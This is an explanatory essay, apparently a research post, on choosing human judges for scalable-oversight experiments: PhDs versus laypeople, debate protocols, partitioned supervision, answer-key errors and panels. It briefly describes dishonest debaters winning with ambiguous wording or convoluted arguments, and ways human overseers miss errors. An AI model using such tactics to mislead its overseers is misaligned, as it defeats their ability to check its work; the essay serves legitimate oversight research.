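If each participant made 20 judgments, the experiment would need about 75 PhDs and 75 laypeople, for a total of 3,000 judgments. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 from their annotators.

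## Which pool better represents people overseeing an AI that exceeds every expert?

PhDs from other fields are probably more like the people who will eventually oversee an AI that exceeds every expert, but laypeople are further behind the AI they judge. Neither pool reproduces the hardest part of the job, judging claims that no living person could check. Researchers mostly discuss how able overseers should be rather than whether they should have doctorates, so the case for either pool rests partly on inference.

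### The case for PhDs from other fields

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell treat finding good judges as an engineering problem. Most social science studies how people ordinarily behave, so it needs ordinary people. AI developers only need good judgments, so they can choose whom to hire, train them, and drop those who judge badly, as long as this doesn't bias the results. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", much as Tetlock's tournament identified forecasters who stayed accurate for years.

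If developers choose careful people to oversee an AI that exceeds every expert, a crowdworker who skims a debate for a flat fee is a poor model of the eventual overseer. If a protocol fails because a third of the judges never read the second half of the transcript, developers could fix that by hiring more careful people, so the failure is weak evidence against the protocol. PhDs from other fields have at least shown that they can work through difficult material, and they still lack the specialist's knowledge. If a protocol fails with them, carelessness and weak reasoning are less likely to be the cause.

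This argument supports selecting judges carefully more than it supports requiring doctorates. Irving and Askell suggest finding good judges by comparing people's verdicts with those of other judges or known experts, which doesn't require a degree.

Selection also won't remove every fault. Recchia and colleagues suggest in *Confirmation bias* that even highly trained judges may assume an AI is competent, because they think nobody would pay them to evaluate an incompetent one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a person auditing an AI may see almost nothing but acceptable work, which makes it hard to stay alert for a rare failure. If one item in 1,000 is bad, an auditor who reviews 40 a day will see a bad one about once every 25 working days. Most oversight experiments don't test this vigilance in either pool, because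 the AI is wrong on a quarter or half of the questions.

### The case for laypeople

Laypeople may reveal an oversight protocol's weaknesses sooner than PhDs, because they start further behind the AI than most PhDs do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes experiments by Joshua Engels and colleagues in which weaker AI models oversaw stronger ones in four games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen model grew stronger. A protocol tested only across a small gap could therefore look reliable but fail across a larger one.

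A protocol that laypeople can use to catch errors also doesn't require the judge to know statistics or be able to read scientific papers. One might then expect it to work at least as well for PhDs.

That is plausible but not guaranteed, because a protocol that helps people who start with low accuracy can harm those who start with high accuracy. Before relying on a success with laypeople, researchers could check whether the protocol also helped those who scored highest without it.

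Cost also matters. Irving and Askell couldn't rule out needing tens of thousands of people to make tens of millions of short judgments. Ten million five-minute judgments would take about 830,000 hours, or a year's work for about 460 full-time employees. A wealthy AI developer could hire that many PhDs, but a university group comparing several versions of a protocol could not. If a PhD costs four times as much per hour as a layperson, the same budget buys four times as many lay judgments, which halves the typical error due to chance.

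### Missing facts and missing ability

Experiments with either pool rely on an analogy. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight*, Bowman and colleagues say their non-experts are in a position analogous to the one they expect everyone to be in with more capable models. Both groups must judge claims they can't verify themselves, but the reasons they can't may be very different.

A chemist who can't judge a claim about gene regulation mostly lacks facts that are in a textbook, and could learn the relevant ones in anywhere from an afternoon to a few months. Someone overseeing an AI that exceeds every expert has no textbook to learn from. More time may not help either if the AI's argument has more steps than a person can keep track of.

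The entries in this table are plausible guesses:

| | Layperson | Out-of-field PhD | Overseer of an AI beyond every expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any people know the missing facts? | Yes | Yes | Not all of them |
| Could the overseer learn what is missing? | Often only over years | Often in hours or months | Perhaps never |
| Can the overseer follow a technical argument that someone explains well? | Sometimes | Usually | Only if it breaks down into steps a person can follow |
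| Who selects and trains the overseer? | Usually nobody, beyond basic checks | A university, for a different purpose | Probably a developer or regulator |

Researchers can stop PhDs from catching up by banning reference works and limiting their time. But this mainly withholds information, which both Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues consider a poor substitute for the future gap between overseers and AI. Laypeople need fewer restrictions, because they can't learn molecular biology in a 20-minute session. Even so, most of what they lack is something that people can learn.

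A larger gap between the judge and the debaters isn't necessarily more realistic. Irving and Askell give the extreme example of two debaters who have seen the result of a coin flip and a judge who hasn't. The debate is useless because there is nothing the judge can check. Holding a physics debate in a language the judge barely reads would also widen the gap. The judge would do worse without becoming any more like a physicist facing an AI that has surpassed every physicist. Using laypeople instead of PhDs widens the gap partly in this way, such as when laypeople misunderstand the question.

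Researchers could imitate an overseer's lack of ability by using arguments whose flaws are hard for anyone to find. UK AISI's agenda mentions earlier human experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous wording or with convoluted arguments whose flaws were hard to locate. Looking up facts helps little against such arguments. An experimenter could give PhDs every reference work they want and lengthen the arguments until the PhDs can no longer follow them in the time available. If the protocol still helps then, the result is better evidence about future overseers than a success with short arguments and no reference works.

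Researchers could also have the same judges oversee a series of increasingly capable models. Comparing laypeople with PhDs tests only two sizes of gap between judge and model, and the pools also differ in knowledge, reasoning and effort, so the results would not reliably predict what happens with a larger gap. Testing one pool with a series of models would come closer to changing only the size of the gap, though stronger models may also make different kinds of mistakes.

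### When specialists are the weak overseers

On some tasks, AI has already caught up with specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each.

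The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had chosen and supplied those problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right every time. The researchers rechecked only disagreements, so they could have missed problems where Astra and the specialist made the same mistake. A sandwiching experiment on tasks where an AI corrects specialists would have nobody to act as the expert, and gap recovered would have no reliable expert score as its upper limit.

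The breadth of physics strengthens the case for out-of-field PhDs. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, and they think specialists in one area would often not know the terms used in another. A black hole researcher overseeing an AI across all of physics is therefore an out-of-field PhD most of the time.

However, the problems all had definite answers, and solving them mostly meant applying known methods to new cases. Chandra and colleagues think current AI agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a better one when they get stuck, so specialists may be able to oversee those decisions. Specialists can also catch weaker models' mistakes, such as when two models used formulas that hold only in five dimensions on a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the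 problems, made subtler errors, so specialists may lose some of their advantage over other PhDs as models improve.

Specialists who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out some answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to use such judgments. Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, each from a different branch of medicine. The researcher picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether the disease is the one in their field. A cardiologist may know that it isn't heart disease without knowing which of the other three it is.

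Let K be the number of options. Among the cases where the specialist says no, let q be the share in which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. Then:

estimated accuracy of the AI = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If K is 4 and q is 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The formula works because the specialist's option is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones, so an AI that is wrong 30% of the time will pick it 10% of the time.

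However, each judgment carries less information. At 70% accuracy, a researcher needs about 386 of these rejections to get an estimate as precise as 100 full answers would give. If mistakes by the specialists shift q by 2 points, the estimate shifts by 6. The method also only estimates how often the AI is right, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

A group of PhDs from different fields could apply this method to questions that span those fields, while laypeople would usually have no specialty to rule out. But each PhD would be judging within their own field, so the results wouldn't show how well PhDs judge outside it.

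### Where the correct answers would come from

Oversight experiments need correct answers, and specialists are not always a reliable source of them. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck apparent mistakes by AI models on six sets of physics questions, matching each question to someone who knew its subfield. In the three sets from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent mistakes to faulty questions, answer keys or grading, and found that the other four were real mistakes by the model.

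Even a few wrong answers in the answer key can ruin a comparison between pools. Suppose an AI answers 2,000 two-option questions and gets 5% wrong, and the key is also wrong on 5%, independently of the AI. The AI will disagree with the key on 190 questions. The AI is wrong on 95 of these and the key is wrong on the other 95, so a perfect judge would appear to catch only half of the AI's errors. If PhDs were better than laypeople at recognising when the AI is right, they would be scored as missing more errors on the questions where the key is wrong.

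Mathematics has a better source of answers, because software can check a formal proof line by line. In 2026, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and OpenAI published a formal proof. Researchers could show judges arguments about results like this and hide the software's verdict. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, and most subjects have no proof checker. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of research problems, points out that in physics, a number that matches the answer key doesn't establish that the argument is valid. If a judge rejected a bad argument for a correct answer, a key with only final answers would wrongly count that as a mistake.

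Researchers can check forecasts and engineering designs by waiting to see what happens. This can take years, and a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability because an event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten.

Researchers can also write questions by starting from the answer. The one problem that Astra failed in *TheoPhysEval* asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Its author knew the answer without solving the problem because the curve came from the equation. Similarly, a researcher could take a proof that software has checked, break one step, and ask judges whether the proof is sound. The researcher would know the answer even if no person could have found the proof. Planted errors may be easier to spot than an AI's own, so this method is better for comparing PhDs with laypeople than for predicting how many real errors either group would catch.

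Researchers could compare the two pools' verdicts even without knowing the correct answers. If a protocol works well enough, the judge's expertise should matter little, so laypeople and PhDs who use it should mostly agree. Frequent disagreement would mean at least one pool is often wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that both are right, because the same persuasive argument could have fooled both.

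### Trained, screened and mixed pools

Researchers could train laypeople instead of using PhDs or untrained laypeople, which would keep recruitment easy. Irving and Askell cite research in which brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. However, laypeople would need many hours of paid training before they made any usable judgments. The main objection is that they may learn the quirks of one model, such as a tendency to hedge when it is wrong, instead of learning to evaluate arguments. Testing them on a new subject with a different model would help show which they had learned.

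Screening generalists from any background avoids using a degree as a proxy for skill, but it can be expensive because researchers have to test many people they won't hire. A screening test also usually needs questions with known answers, while overseers of advanced AI will have to judge questions without them. Selecting judges partly by how often they agree with one another, as Khan and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but judges can also agree because the same misleading argument fooled them all.

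A panel could combine the two pools. Irving and Askell point to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote is more accurate than its individual members if each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. With 11 independent judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 37% if each is right 45% of the time. Such a panel needs 11 judgments per question, and its members' errors won't be independent if they all read the same argument from the same AI. Adding PhDs to a lay panel would help most if the two groups fell for different arguments.

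UK AISI lists as open questions whether panels would improve if confident judges got more weight or if judges talked before they voted. Giving confident judges more weight helps only if they are right more often. Discussion would let one chemist explain a flaw to ten laypeople, but the chemist could also persuade them all of something false.

Finally, researchers could match the pool to the protocol's intended use. If the protocol is meant to help the public judge a chatbot's medical advice, laypeople are the actual overseers. For checking code an AI wrote for its own research, programmers from other projects would be a better match, since UK AISI expects auditors to be unfamiliar with much of the code they review. For deciding whether to release an AI that exceeds every expert, a small group of carefully selected people with plenty of time and access to specialists would be the closest match.

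Matching participants to the eventual overseers requires a separate experiment for each use, which is expensive. It also requires knowing who will oversee the most capable systems and what tools they will have, which nobody knows yet. When the intended use is unclear, testing both pools is safer. A protocol that helps people at several levels of ability, in several subjects, is more likely to keep working as AI surpasses the best experts than one tested on a single group.
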